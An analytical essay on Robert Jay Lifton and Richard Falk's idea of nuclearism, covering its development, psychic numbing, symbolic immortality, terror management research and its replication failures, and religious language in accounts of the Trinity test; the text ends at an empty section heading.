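# Nuclearism: Faith in Nuclear Weapons as a Source of Security and Salvation

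## What did Lifton and Falk mean by nuclearism?

Nuclearism is psychological, political and military dependence on nuclear weapons. Governments and their citizens come to treat the bomb as the answer to their problems, above all their own security. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1926–2025) gave the word this meaning. In 1982 he and Richard Falk, who taught international law at Princeton, argued against nuclearism in their book *Indefensible Weapons*. They held that the dependence had taken on a religious form and left the people who relied on the weapons in greater danger.

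Lifton came to the subject through Hiroshima. He stayed in the city from April to September 1962 and interviewed 73 survivors, according to *リフトンを日本人はどのように読んできたか*, a study of how Japanese readers have read his work. *Beyond the “Empire of Trauma”* quotes his memoir, where he explains that nobody had attempted a comprehensive psychological study of the bombing in the seventeen years since. His book on the survivors, *Death in Life*, won the National Book Award in Science in 1969. In Scientific American's *Twins of the Apocalypse*, an excerpt from a late book of his, Lifton describes rumours in Hiroshima after the attack that trees, grass and flowers would never grow there again and that nobody could live there for seventy-five years. The cherry trees blossomed the next spring. In an interview that Mitchell (2023) reprints in *Robert Jay Lifton On Nuclearism and Oppenheimerism*, Lifton says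 that after studying the survivors he turned to the other side of the bomb and asked what had happened to the people who made it and used it.

Falk, a friend of Lifton's, had worked on the law of war during the Vietnam War. In 1973, after American forces had sprayed herbicide over the Vietnamese countryside, he proposed a United Nations convention against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of the environment.

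By the time Lifton and Falk wrote together, the United States and the Soviet Union had been in a nuclear arms race for three decades. Connery (1983), a Jesuit's review of their book *Indefensible Weapons* for a Catholic medical journal, summarises Falk's account of the race. American governments tried from the start to keep the nuclear advantage, which was easy until the Soviets built a bomb and became steadily harder afterwards. Both sides ended up with enough weapons to destroy the world many times over.

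### Deterrence and psychic numbing

The official reason for these arsenals was deterrence, the prevention of an attack by threatening retaliation that would do the attacker more harm than the attack could bring in gains. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, meaning that a country keeps enough well-protected weapons to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the society that launched it. A rival who believes this has no reason to strike first. To make the threat believable, a government must seriously prepare to fire weapons it hopes never to use. When both sides can retaliate in this way, the arrangement is called Mutual Assured Destruction. Wojcik (1997) points out in *Secular Apocalyptic Themes in the Nuclear Era* that the arsenals meant to prevent a war also made the self-destruction of humanity a real possibility.

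In August 1970, on the twenty-fifth anniversary of Hiroshima, Lifton told the student journalist Frank Rich that he had "never had much faith" in deterrence, because it rested on inherently unstable machines and people, and because each new layer of weapons could upset the balance. In *After 25 Years, Bomb Awaits*, Rich also reports Lifton's impression that the public worried less about the bomb than it had ten years before. People were learning to live with it, which Lifton called "perhaps a dubious achievement".

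Lifton attributed that calm to psychic numbing, a reduced capacity to feel in the face of mass death or its threat. In his last interview, *War Begets War* by Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista (2025), he defined it as "the inability or disinclination to feel". He applied the term to traumatised soldiers, in whom it alternates with anxiety, to the makers of the bomb, and to ordinary citizens. As Connery summarises the argument, citizens numb themselves easily because they have no experience of nuclear war and can blot out the pictures that reading and imagination would otherwise supply. Lifton allowed that some numbing is helpful, since a surgeon could hardly work without it, but he objected that numbing about nuclear weapons kept people from reacting to a real menace.

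The concept of numbing is weaker when applied to the public than in its clinical use. When a soldier cannot feel anything after a massacre, the loss is visible, but a citizen who shows no fear of nuclear war may be numb or may simply think war is unlikely, and an observer can't tell which.

### From a religion to a security policy

In a passage on Hiroshima reproduced in Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, Lifton writes of a "completely technological deity" whose reign began with the bombing. He finds the usual metaphors, the genie out of the bottle and Pandora's box, inadequate and asks for new myths to describe the human relationship to this deity. At this point he treats the deity as something that has happened to people, and does not yet describe anyone as worshipping it.

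In a 1970 essay in Partisan Review, Lifton described "the religion of nuclearism" as "an attitude of worship toward weapons of destruction", together with a dependence on them "to solve otherwise baffling human problems". At its most extreme, he added, people invest in the weapons the sense of immortality that they have lost. Lifton (1970) lists the ways in which people feel that part of them will outlast death, which are through their children, their works, a religious afterlife, the permanence of nature, or moments so intense that time seems to stop. He called this symbolic immortality and thought that nuclear weapons had put it in doubt, since a large enough war would leave no children, no one to read their works, and perhaps little of the natural world.

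In this first version, nuclearism was one case of a broader habit. Lifton thought that people who had lost their older sources of continuity were turning to technology as a substitute, sometimes even deifying it. He did not object to every instance of this, and he saw the space programme as a great adventure, but he called the habit "grotesque" when the technology was weaponry. He saw it throughout the world, not just in America.

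The 1970 definition does not mention safety. Lifton told Rich in the same year that Americans rely on the bomb and "build an illusion of security around it", although possessing it endangers both the possessor and everyone else. The ideas of a religion and of false protection thus began as separate arguments.

*The Broken Connection* (1979) treated the bomb as part of a general theory of how people live with death. According to Kirkus Reviews, it started from the idea that human beings seek an "immortality system", and that the familiar ones, from family to creative work, were showing strain, with nuclear arms a major cause. Bregman's *The Death of Everyone* (2014) identifies the key step in the argument, which is that an individual death can have meaning if something continues afterwards, but the death of everyone leaves nothing to continue. This gave nuclearism a motive that the short passage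 of 1970 had only sketched. It also made nuclearism paradoxical, because in this account people sought their lost continuity in the weapons that had threatened it.

*Indefensible Weapons* (1982) shifted the emphasis of the concept from worship, which had come first in 1970, to security. In Connery's summary, nuclearism "consists in entrusting our security to nuclear weapons". He reports that Lifton found this curiously inconsistent, since people were seeking safety in ever larger numbers of the weapons that had undermined it in the first place. The emphasis on security suited a book that aimed to change policy and needed to persuade people who had never revered nuclear weapons.

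Lifton wrote the book's first eleven chapters, under the heading "Imagining the real", and Falk wrote the next eight, under "Political anatomy of nuclearism". They wrote the conclusion together, according to the table of contents reproduced in ISSEP's *Lifton & Falk (1982). Indefensible weapons*. Sharp notes in a review of *Indefensible Weapons* that Lifton's half grew out of his Massey Lectures, a Canadian series. It runs from "Nuclear illusions" and a chapter on security to "The image of extinction", "Nuclear fundamentalism" and "On numbing and feeling", so the religious theme had kept a place in the argument. Falk's half traces the political history and the damage that secrecy did to democratic control. Both wanted a movement away from nuclearism. Critics such as Glynn, in *Anti-nuclear fantasies*, thought the two men's real quarrel was with Western policy.

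The illusions are the most concrete part of Lifton's case. Lifton (1987), in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, lists seven:

- that a nuclear war could stay limited and under control;
- that knowing what to expect would help;
- that preparations such as evacuation plans would work;
- that shelters would save their occupants;
- that people under attack would behave stoically and help one another;
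- that some unseen hand would rebuild the cities afterwards;
- that the scenarios for building up arsenals and fighting with them were rational.

Some of these beliefs can be checked against facts. Wojcik cites a *Life* magazine cover story claiming that a shelter would protect ninety-seven people out of a hundred, but he writes that most fallout shelters within ten miles of an explosion would have burned or suffocated the people inside. The last illusion is harder to test, because calling it an illusion means judging a whole way of reasoning. Strategists who disagreed with Lifton would have called their scenarios an attempt to be rational about a terrible subject.

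Lifton's 1987 essay also gives a sharper definition of nuclearism, as an ideology in which people cling to the weapons for strength, protection and threat, "whatever the evidence that they do only the last". This definition adds indifference to evidence. Someone who depends on a lock, a bank or a vaccine can stop depending on it when it fails, but Lifton was describing a dependence that evidence of failure does not reduce.

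### Three claims in one word

By the late 1980s, anyone who used the word "nuclearism" was claiming that people depend on nuclear weapons, that this dependence has a religious form, and that it makes them less safe. Lifton joined these three claims into one argument. He argued that people cling to the weapons as they would to a god because they need protection from death, that this makes them overlook evidence of danger, and that the danger grows as a result. But the claims are logically separate and need different kinds of evidence.

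Dependence is the easiest to show because it appears in policies, budgets and what officials say they are counting on. It does not imply faith or error. Ritchie (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and Putin's War*, uses nuclearism to mean an ideology that frames the weapons as legitimate and necessary within a particular conception of security. This definition does not require worship, since a defence minister could hold the ideology with distaste, pay for the missiles every year, and be right that they prevent an invasion.

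People can have a religious attitude toward nuclear weapons without relying on them for protection. Lifton's 1987 essay mentions fundamentalists who saw nuclear belligerence as carrying out God's design. For them, the weapons had a sacred meaning whether or not they deterred anybody. Others can depend on the weapons without sharing that attitude. *The Counterculture's New Mind*, an openly hostile review in First Things of a later book by Lifton and Eric Markusen, reports that the two attributed a delusion of security to supporters of deterrence in general, but a quasi-religious hope of salvation only to some extreme cases. Their prototype for these cases was the physicist Edward Teller, who championed bigger bombs. If that summary is fair, Lifton had come to think that only a minority of those who depended on the weapons had a religious attitude toward them.

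The claim about safety is about the world, so its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone reveres nuclear weapons. A faulty radar or a misread order can start a war between governments whose officials regard their missiles as dull equipment, and Lifton described this kind of instability to Rich in 1970. People can also be right for poor reasons, so proof that a strategist worshipped the bomb would not show that the bomb failed to protect him. Sharp, a sympathetic reviewer, wrote that deterrence is politically and emotionally almost as destructive as the war "it prevents". Sharp thus concedes that deterrence protects people and objects to the harm it does, which is a different complaint from Lifton's.

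### How the word widened

Lifton went on using the term for another four decades, but what he emphasized kept changing. In a mid-2000s speech at Amherst College, which Olanoff reports in *Lifton condemns nuclear weapons; gives theory of atrocity*, he again spoke of "the worship of these weapons" and said their apocalyptic power leads people to see them as God's work. In the 2023 interview that Mitchell reprints, he defined nuclearism without mentioning worship, as the embrace of the weapons to solve human problems "and the commitment to their use". Lifton's early example was conversations at Los Alamos between the physicists Robert Oppenheimer and Niels Bohr, who imagined that such a terrible weapon might also do good by preventing all future wars. This example fits the embrace of the weapons better than the commitment to their use, since the two men hoped for an end to war.

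Lifton also applied the word to reactors. In *The Climate Swerve* (2017) he criticised the climate scientist James Hansen for supporting nuclear power as a remedy for global warming, and called this position "climate nuclearism". Truthdig's *The Climate Swerve*, a review of the book, reports his objection that Hansen was dangerously understating the risks of atomic energy. This use keeps very little of the original concept. A reactor threatens nobody with retaliation, and an engineer may favour it after comparing its risks with those of coal. The two uses share only the charge that people embrace a nuclear technology as a solution and ignore its dangers, and whether that charge is right depends on how large the dangers are.

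The last interview took place at Lifton's home in September 2024, and *Daedalus* published it in 2025, after his death. In it he coined the term "warism" for embracing war to solve human problems, as nuclearism does with the bomb. Warism involves a high degree of militarism, with force always in reserve. He thought superpowers were especially prone to it because they cannot bear to lose, and he gave the example of the first Iraq war, which he saw as an attempt to reverse the defeat in Vietnam.

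In the same conversation he called thinking in terms of deterrence "a form of nuclearism". This is a broader definition than the 1982 book used, at least in Falk's half. As Connery reads him, Falk was willing to keep a strictly defensive force of perhaps ten or more weapons while the larger change in thinking took place, so a small deterrent could be a step away from nuclearism. Under the later definition, anyone who defends even that force on grounds of deterrence is a nuclearist, so calling them one no longer helps to decide whether they are mistaken.

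Lifton himself asked why, if nuclearism is so prevalent and so dangerous, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. He answered that "we don't know" exactly, but suggested that peace movements and the memory of Hiroshima might have mattered more than deterrence.

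## How could fear of the bomb turn into faith in it?

Lifton tried to explain why some people who feared nuclear weapons came to depend on them and even revere them. He thought the bomb had put in doubt people's sense of symbolic immortality, the feeling that they will live on in some way after death. In his account, people who lose this feeling look for a replacement, and some find it in the weapons, which seem to determine whether anything continues at all.

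### Five ways of living on

Lifton described this feeling in Partisan Review as a person's inner connection with the human past and future. It doesn't require belief in an afterlife. Lifton pointed out in 1987 that people regularly imagine a world that goes on without them, which is why they buy life insurance and write wills. They find it much harder to imagine that no one will be left to inherit.

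The feeling takes five forms, which Lifton called modes:

| Mode | How a person lives on | Example | What a nuclear war could take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Through descendants | A grandmother who sees her own habits in her grandchildren | The descendants |
| Theological | Through an afterlife or another spiritual victory over death | A Christian who expects to rise from the dead | Churches and congregations, and perhaps the conviction itself |
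| Creative | Through works and influence | A teacher whose pupils go on to teach others | The pupils, readers and libraries |
| Natural | Through the permanence of nature | A farmer who expects the hills and seasons to outlast him | Much of the living world |
| Experiential | In a state so intense that time and death seem to vanish | A mystic at prayer | Nothing, for as long as the person is alive |

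Lifton believed that societies had moved from one mode to another before. His main example was the Darwinian revolution, which weakened people's sense of continuity through God but supplied a new one through biological descent. He thought Hiroshima had mostly weakened existing sources of continuity rather than supplying a new one.

The theological mode fits this argument awkwardly, because a Christian can reply that heaven does not depend on the survival of the earth. According to Bregman, Albert Schweitzer and Shirley Jackson Case recognised early in the twentieth century how much ideas about the end of the world had mattered to the New Testament, but saw no use for such ideas in modern life. Later theologians, including Emil Brunner and Jürgen Moltmann, used them extensively. Bregman finds the results ambiguous at best, because these writers still had to make hope vivid to readers already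 gripped by the prospect of universal catastrophe. The bomb may therefore have weakened religious hope without refuting it. Lifton thought that the speed of historical change was also wearing down religious imagery.

The experiential mode largely escapes the threat. Lifton claimed in Partisan Review that nuclear weapons call every mode into question, but he listed only the other four. He suggested that people were turning to drugs and other ecstatic states because they had stopped believing in those four. He described a new, changeable way of life he called Protean as another response to this loss. One person who had lost a sense of continuity might turn to drugs and another to missiles. Lifton's theory explains why both are searching for something, but not why a particular person settles on a weapon.

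### From terror to awe to embrace

Lifton gave his plainest account of how people could come to put their faith in nuclear weapons in *The Age of ‘Trickle-Down Nuclearism’ Is Almost Upon Us*, a November 1999 article for the Los Angeles Times. People normally associate the weapons with terror, revulsion and a kind of awe, he wrote. But he argued that people can go further and embrace the weapons to claim and experience their infinite power.

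A military planner may at first fear that the weapons could kill everyone he knows. Because their power is far beyond any human scale, his fear can start to resemble the reverence that people have felt for gods and storms. Unlike a storm, though, a warhead is something his government can own and he can target, so he may come to feel that some of the power is his. Lifton called this an identification with the weapons.

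Unlike ordinary weapons, nuclear weapons seemed godlike to the planner because they could both destroy the world and stop others from destroying it. If the arsenal keeps the world going, then children, books and forests survive because of it. The planner gets back the continuity that the weapons had taken from him, but he now depends on them for it.

Lifton wrote that planners in both superpowers had this state of mind, but his article does not follow any of them through the three stages. A planner could also have come to depend on the weapons without terror or awe, by reasoning that a country without missiles would be at the mercy of a country with them. A researcher would need diaries, interviews or repeated surveys to find out whether the fear came first.

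The sequence is also hard to reconcile with psychic numbing, which Lifton saw in both citizens and weapons makers, because numb people have little terror to convert into awe. Numbing may dull the horror of the weapons and leave their grandeur intact, but it would not explain why they seem grand. In an April 1984 address, the religion scholar Chernus called numbing invaluable for understanding attitudes to the bomb, but only half of the explanation. He thought people also found images of the bomb appealing and satisfying, mostly in ways they did not notice.

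People felt this kind of appeal long before 1945. The philosopher William James, who died in 1910, found in military literature a mystical love of war that arguments about costs and benefits did not affect. According to the Ernest Becker Foundation's *Who in Their Right Mind Wants War?*, he recognised that the horrors of war increase its fascination. This makes the last part of Lifton's sequence more believable, since people evidently can love what might kill them, but it makes the first part less necessary. Soldiers before the atomic age could expect their countries, families and churches to outlast them, so the loss of symbolic immortality cannot explain why war attracted them.

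### Why greater danger could mean greater attachment

If Lifton was right, fear of nuclear weapons and attachment to them strengthen each other. Bigger arsenals make extinction easier to imagine, which weakens the older sources of continuity and leaves people with a stronger need for a substitute. They turn to the weapons because they already have them and nothing else seems strong enough to hold off the other side's. They therefore want more weapons, as does the rival country, and the danger grows again.

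Ordinary strategic reasoning can also make support for nuclear weapons rise with the danger. If the Soviet Union builds missiles that can destroy American missiles in their silos, an American government has a reason to build more, and public support for the new weapons may rise. Evidence that danger and support rise together therefore does not confirm Lifton's account.

It would count against Lifton's theory if people turned away from the weapons whenever the danger became vivid. It would also count against the theory if people with a secure faith, large families or lasting work behind them were just as attached to the weapons as people with none of these, because the theory says that the attachment replaces something lost. Another finding against it would be that planners lost confidence after a serious false alarm and regained it only after engineers had fixed the fault, since their confidence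 would then be based on evidence.

Lifton himself reported something close to the first of these findings. In the 1980s scientists warned that smoke and dust from even a limited nuclear war might block the sun and destroy plant life, an effect called nuclear winter. Lifton thought that people were absorbing this image, becoming more aware of the nuclear threat, and increasingly rejecting the idea that a world full of such weapons was normal. In this case, a more frightening picture of the danger went together with less attachment to the weapons. He saw the opposite reaction in others, who admitted that nobody could win a nuclear war and then embraced the idea of winning more fiercely. Both reactions may well have occurred, but a theory that allows for both needs a way to predict who will have which, and Lifton did not provide one.

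He also made his argument depend less on the physical facts. When new calculations in 1986 cast doubt on nuclear winter, he replied that the psychological issue was not whether it would really destroy all life. Nuclear winter stood for the idea of a nuclear end, he argued, and the other effects of a nuclear war were bad enough to justify that idea. This is reasonable as a claim about what frightens people, but he was asking readers to keep an image after some of the evidence for it had weakened, and he criticised supporters of the weapons for a more extreme version of the same thing.

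As a hostile reviewer in First Things complained, Lifton and Markusen treated strong opposition to their ideas as resistance to having a delusion pointed out, so strategists could hardly supply counter-evidence by disagreeing.

### What the seven illusions were for

People who depend on nuclear weapons still know that the weapons could kill them. Lifton's seven illusions made this knowledge easier to live with, because each was something a frightened person would want to believe.

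Before a war, the illusion of rationality lets the public leave the matter to war planners. The illusions of foreknowledge and preparation keep ordinary people believing that they can improve their own chances.

The illusion of limit and control lets people believe that the first explosion of a war need not be the end of everything. The illusion of protection lets them hope that their own families will survive, and the illusion of stoic behaviour lets them count on their neighbours. Lifton compared this last ideal to the Boy Scouts, partly to criticise the strategist Herman Kahn, who had warned against a kind of hypochondria about radiation.

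The illusion of recovery comes closest to symbolic immortality. If people rebuild the cities after a nuclear war, there will be grandchildren and readers again, and history will continue as it has after other disasters.

An American government report of 1956 shows officials and their advisers encouraging several of these beliefs. Lifton takes his account of it from the historian William Vandercook. The National Security Council and the civil defence administration had asked a panel that included psychiatrists and other physicians how awareness of possible annihilation affected the public. The panel firmly believed that the country could prepare "effective psychological defenses" against a nuclear attack. It warned that stressing annihilation would make people want to avoid nuclear war whatever the sacrifice and would weaken support for policies that risked one. It recommended calm local discussion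 groups across the country and suggested that a nuclear disaster might become an opportunity for resolute survivors. Officials showed little enthusiasm for carrying out the programme, and Vandercook doubted that anyone could persuade people to see annihilation as an opportunity.

The panel's advice supports Lifton's claim that professionals promoted reassuring beliefs, but its fate suggests that these beliefs were not easy to spread. Lifton also wrote that most Americans were just beginning to give up the illusions when President Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, replaced them with a single "grand illusion". People who stopped trusting shelters after learning what a nuclear explosion does had made an ordinary mistake and corrected it. An illusion is evidence of nuclearism in Lifton's strict sense only if someone keeps believing it after seeing the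 evidence against it.

At its most extreme, the hope of recovery became a hope of defeating death by outliving the end of the world. Lifton described a fantasy in which a new Adam and Eve survive the nuclear holocaust, repopulate the earth and improve on the people who lived there before.

### Aum Shinrikyo and "trickle-down nuclearism"

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to act on a fantasy of this kind. In March 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway. They had also stockpiled botulinum toxin and anthrax and tried to use them. The cult's guru, Shoko Asahara, called its chemical and biological weapons "energy-saving atomic bombs". Lifton, who wrote a book about the group, argued that they were substitutes for the nuclear weapons Asahara had wanted but found harder to get.

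Asahara's life fits some steps of Lifton's mechanism better than others. He was obsessed with Hiroshima from early on and predicted that Japan would soon suffer many more attacks like it. This could indicate terror, though people can prophesy a disaster without fearing it. He clearly embraced the weapons, because he pursued them and planned to use them. He intended to release far more sarin in Tokyo to set off a third world war, which would become a nuclear holocaust and then a biblical Armageddon that only he and his disciples would survive. He expected weapons that threatened everyone's future to secure the future of a chosen few, so he had invested his hope of continuing in them.

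Lifton used the case to introduce what he called trickle-down nuclearism. During the Cold War only a country with huge resources could build a nuclear arsenal, so the emotions that went with the weapons stayed more or less within the great powers. As smaller states and eventually small groups become able to acquire such weapons, he argued, the emotions spread to them too. He saw the same attraction on the American far right. Timothy McVeigh, who used a fertiliser bomb to attack a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, carried *The Turner Diaries* everywhere. This neo-Nazi novel ends with white revolutionaries winning a nuclear war and killing all Jews and non-white people. Lifton conceded that no treaty could get rid of such fantasies, but he thought that any step to reduce the weapons or their testing would leave less to sustain them.

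Aum is weak evidence about nuclear strategists, however. Asahara wanted the explosions, while Lifton's Cold War planners valued the weapons partly for their power to stop destruction. A strategist who relies on deterrence counts a single explosion as a failure. Lifton also picked the case because of how it turned out. Millions of people in Japan grew up with the memory of Hiroshima and never joined a cult, so the memory can't explain much without other factors, such as Asahara's megalomania and his hold over his followers. At most, Aum shows that somebody can look to weapons of mass destruction for his own survival, not how common this is among people whose job is to prevent a war.

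### Do thoughts of death change what people support?

Lifton worked from interviews and historical interpretation. Experimental psychologists have tested a related idea called terror management theory. It holds that people protect themselves from the fear of death by holding on to their culture's beliefs and values. As *Not so terrifying after all?* summarizes the theory, these assure people that their lives have meaning and that others will remember them. This assurance resembles symbolic immortality. If the theory is right, reminding people of their own death, which psychologists call mortality salience, should make them defend their culture more strongly.

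In 2006 Tom Pyszczynski, Abdolhossein Abdollahi and colleagues used this method to study extreme violence. *Thoughts of Death Increase Support for Extreme Actions* (2006), a news release from the University of Colorado at Colorado Springs, describes two experiments. In Iran, 40 undergraduates heard two statements they believed fellow students had written, one for and one against suicide attacks on American targets. Students who had first answered questions about their own death viewed the statement supporting the attacks more favourably than the other students did, and were more willing to consider joining such a cause.

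The American experiment comes closer to Lifton's subject. The researchers gave each of 127 students at Rutgers University a booklet that made them think about their own death, the attacks of 11 September 2001 or dental pain, which is unpleasant but unrelated to death. The students then answered questions about extreme military measures, from the use of nuclear and chemical weapons to pre-emptive strikes on countries that might threaten the United States. Thinking about death or 11 September increased support for these measures, most of all among conservatives. Students in both countries showed little support for extreme measures after neutral reminders.

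If the groups were equal in size, each had about 42 people in the American experiment and about 20 in the Iranian one, and chance differences between groups that small can easily look like an effect. The questions also combined nuclear weapons with other kinds of force and asked about using them. A deterrence strategist depends on nuclear weapons but hopes nobody will use them, so even a solid result would be better evidence about belligerence than about the dependence Lifton and Falk described.

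*Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* reports another study, with 111 participants, in which thinking about death did not directly raise support for an attack on Iran. The difference in support was 0.16 of a standard deviation, well within what chance could produce. Thinking about death did make people somewhat more inclined to think in terms of justice (4.91 against 4.49 on average).

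In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories tried to repeat the basic effect with far more people, over 2,200 in total. They reran a 1994 experiment in which students who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. To find out whether expert advice helps a replication succeed, about half of the laboratories designed the study themselves from the published description, while the others followed a procedure developed with some of the original authors. Neither group reproduced the effect. The final estimate of the effect was 0.07 of a standard deviation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, which includes zero.

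Defenders of the theory had two main objections. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original authors had said beforehand that they would not run the study then. Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who had led the 2006 experiments, also argued that the team had departed from its registered plan. When they kept only the studies with at least 40 people in each condition, they found a significant effect.

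Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, examined this dispute by analysing the data under 45 rules for whom to include. They calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With almost everyone included (2,211 people), the data favoured no effect over a uniform positive effect by about ten to one. With the selections that Chatard's team preferred, which left between 225 and 699 people, the data hardly favoured either side. Of the 45 analyses, 43 favoured no effect and the other two favoured an effect only weakly. The choice of rules therefore matters less than it first appears, because the rules under which the effect appears also exclude most of the data.

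Many Labs 4 did not repeat the 2006 experiments, and its result does not prove them wrong. But Pyszczynski and his colleagues were building on the effect that the 21 laboratories failed to find. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports that the effect on patriotism also failed to appear among 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and 784 Americans online.

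Hundreds of earlier studies did report such effects. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues reviewed between 643 and 825 of them in *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025). Many positive results are weaker evidence if journals rarely print negative ones, and some of the early samples were tiny, with only 32 participants in the first experiment on the theory. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* combined 64 results on whether the effect of thinking about death depends on which social norm people have in mind. The average effect was small to medium, at 0.34, and it shrank after corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis. If some of this effect is real, it complicates Lifton's argument, because thoughts of death would then strengthen whatever norm people have in mind, and in a peace movement that could turn them against the weapons.

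The failures may lie in the later stages of the process. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) tested only whether writing about death makes thoughts of death come to mind more easily. In 22 laboratories in 11 countries, 3,447 students wrote about their own death or about dental pain. Some of them then filled in fragments such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words out of a possible six, so the writing task had a small effect. The death-related words were most common immediately after the task and became rarer after a short delay, whereas terror management theorists had argued that people first suppress thoughts of death and show the effects later. Rife and colleagues suggest that researchers can make people think about death without making them defend their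 culture. They gathered their data from spring 2020 onwards, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when students in both groups may already have had death on their minds.

Survey evidence is somewhat stronger for the idea that danger changes political attitudes than for the idea that fear of death does. Jost, Rule and Sterling (2017) reviewed 134 samples with 369,525 people in 16 countries. They found no reliable link between fear of death and conservatism, but people who saw the world as threatening tended to be more conservative (correlations of 0.12 to 0.31). Conservatism is a poor stand-in for trust in nuclear weapons, but the pattern suggests that people may respond to danger without seeking immortality.

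None of these experiments tests Lifton's premise directly, because they ask people to think about their own death, while in his theory the bomb threatens the death of everyone. *How Is Existential Threat Related to Intergroup Conflict?* treats research on personal death and research on fears for a group's future as separate lines of work. A better test would ask some people to think about human extinction, others about their own death and others about dental pain, and then measure how much they trust a nuclear arsenal to protect them. Lifton's theory implies that the people who thought about extinction should trust it most, even after reading about nuclear weapons accidents. If they did, researchers would still have to rule out compensatory control, the hypothesis that people who feel powerless put more trust in God, government or technology, whether or not they are thinking about death.

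## What was religious about reliance on the bomb?

Lifton argued that fear turns into attachment and finally into what he called worship, so he needed evidence of religion as well as fear. But people can mean three different things when they call an attitude toward a weapon religious.

People who call reliance on the bomb religious may mean only that someone uses religious language about it. A physicist who calls an explosion a miracle need not believe anything unusual. They may instead mean that the weapon has a religious function, because people get from it some of what others get from a religion, such as a purpose in life, deliverance from danger, or the sense that something of them will continue after death. Someone can rely on a missile for all of this and still write about it in plain technical language. Or they may mean actual worship, in which people treat the weapon as sacred, devote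 themselves to it, and perhaps pray to it.

A historian can show religious language with a quotation. To show a religious function, the historian has to find out what people hoped to get from the weapon and what they would have lost without it. Worship should be visible in what people do, and it is by far the hardest of the three to find in the history of nuclear weapons.

### What witnesses wrote about the Trinity test

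The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test its organisers called Trinity. William L. Laurence, a science reporter for The New York Times, wrote the most openly religious account. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory that built the bomb, quotes him writing that time stood still and that he felt present at "the moment of Creation when the Lord said: Let there be light". Today in Science History excerpts his Times article of 26 September, in which he wrote of "a light not of this world".

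Lifton counted moments when time seems to stop as one way people feel that they outlast death, so Laurence may have been recording a religious experience as well as writing in a religious style. But he was also working for the Army. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, had asked the managing editor of the Times to lend him the reporter, according to Los Alamos Historical Society's *A Journalist at Trinity and Over Nagasaki*. World War II on Deadline's *William L. Laurence witnesses the bombing of Nagasaki* (2020) recounts that the Army wanted him for public relations and that he wrote press releases and the project's official history. The War Department's own release about the test, which the Trinity Atomic Web Site reproduces, is similarly lofty, describing the scientists as "pioneers into another age" who knew that one false move would blast them "into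 eternity".

Laurence kept watching nuclear tests for years. Undark's *‘Atomic Bill’ and the Birth of the Bomb* (2017) describes him on the bridge of a ship with 14 other reporters in May 1956, watching "a new universe burst into existence" as he had several times before. He may have been sincere, but he was only one journalist, with a taste for grandeur.

A secret memorandum from Groves to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, is better evidence because it wasn't written for the public. *The Test* (Groves, 1945) includes the impressions of Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell, who was in a shelter 10,000 yards from the explosion. Farrell thought a line from the Gospels expressed what many there felt as they waited: "Lord, I believe; help Thou mine unbelief." He wrote that most of them, "Christian, Jew and Atheist", were praying harder than ever before. Afterwards, the roar made them feel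 "blasphemous" for tampering with forces that had belonged to the Almighty.

This is religious language, and some of it may be religious feeling, but its object isn't the bomb. The scientists' half-belief was in their own calculations. They prayed that the test would work, and Farrell does not suggest that anyone prayed to the device. A man who fears he has blasphemed still thinks of God as the greater power. In the Amherst speech that Olanoff reported, Lifton spoke of worship and of God's work as if they were the same thing, but someone who thinks God made the bomb for a purpose worships God and regards the bomb as a tool.

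Farrell came closer to a religious function when he described a feeling in the shelter that those present at the bomb's "nativity" should dedicate their lives to seeing that it was always used for good. Religion can give people this sense of mission, but so can secular work such as founding a hospital.

Groves himself used the word "faith," saying that he and two leading scientific administrators, James Conant and Vannevar Bush, felt the test had justified the faith of those who started the project. He compared his three years in charge to crossing Niagara Falls on a tightrope while assuring everyone that it could be done. This was faith that an engineering project would work, and he would have known within seconds if it had failed. The success did not make him feel safe, either. When he saw that the blast had torn a steel tower from its foundations half a mile away, he told Stimson that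 he no longer considered the Pentagon a safe shelter from such a bomb.

Others mixed awe with ordinary reactions. In the National Security Archive's *James B. Conant's Eyewitness Account*, Conant described white light filling the sky "like the end of the world". The physicist Ernest Lawrence noticed a hushed murmuring "bordering on reverence" among the people around him, but when a colleague told him this was the greatest single event in human history, he recorded the remark with "etc. etc." Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later said he had thought of the Hindu line "I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds". His fellow physicist Isidor Rabi remembered him arriving at base camp with a strut like one in the film *High Noon*. Rabi was soon passing round a bottle of whiskey, according to a history of the test from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

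Enrico Fermi dropped small pieces of paper from about six feet before, during and after the blast wave, saw that it carried them two and a half metres, and estimated the force of the explosion at ten thousand tons of TNT. Hans Bethe compared the fireball to a giant magnesium flare. Kenneth Bainbridge, who had organised the test, was relieved that he would not have to walk up to an unexploded bomb and find out what was wrong with it. Harvard Gazette's *Now I have become death, the destroyer of the worlds* (2025), which collects many such recollections, quotes the physicist Robert Christy calling the explosion simply "a dramatic thing".

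Norris Bradbury, another physicist at the test, offered an explanation for the grand language that doesn't involve religious belief. He said that people understand most experiences by comparing them with earlier ones, and that the bomb fitted nobody's preconceptions. Someone with no comparable experience may well liken it to the Creation or the end of the world, because these are the largest events he has heard of.

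### Did the bomb save the soldiers?

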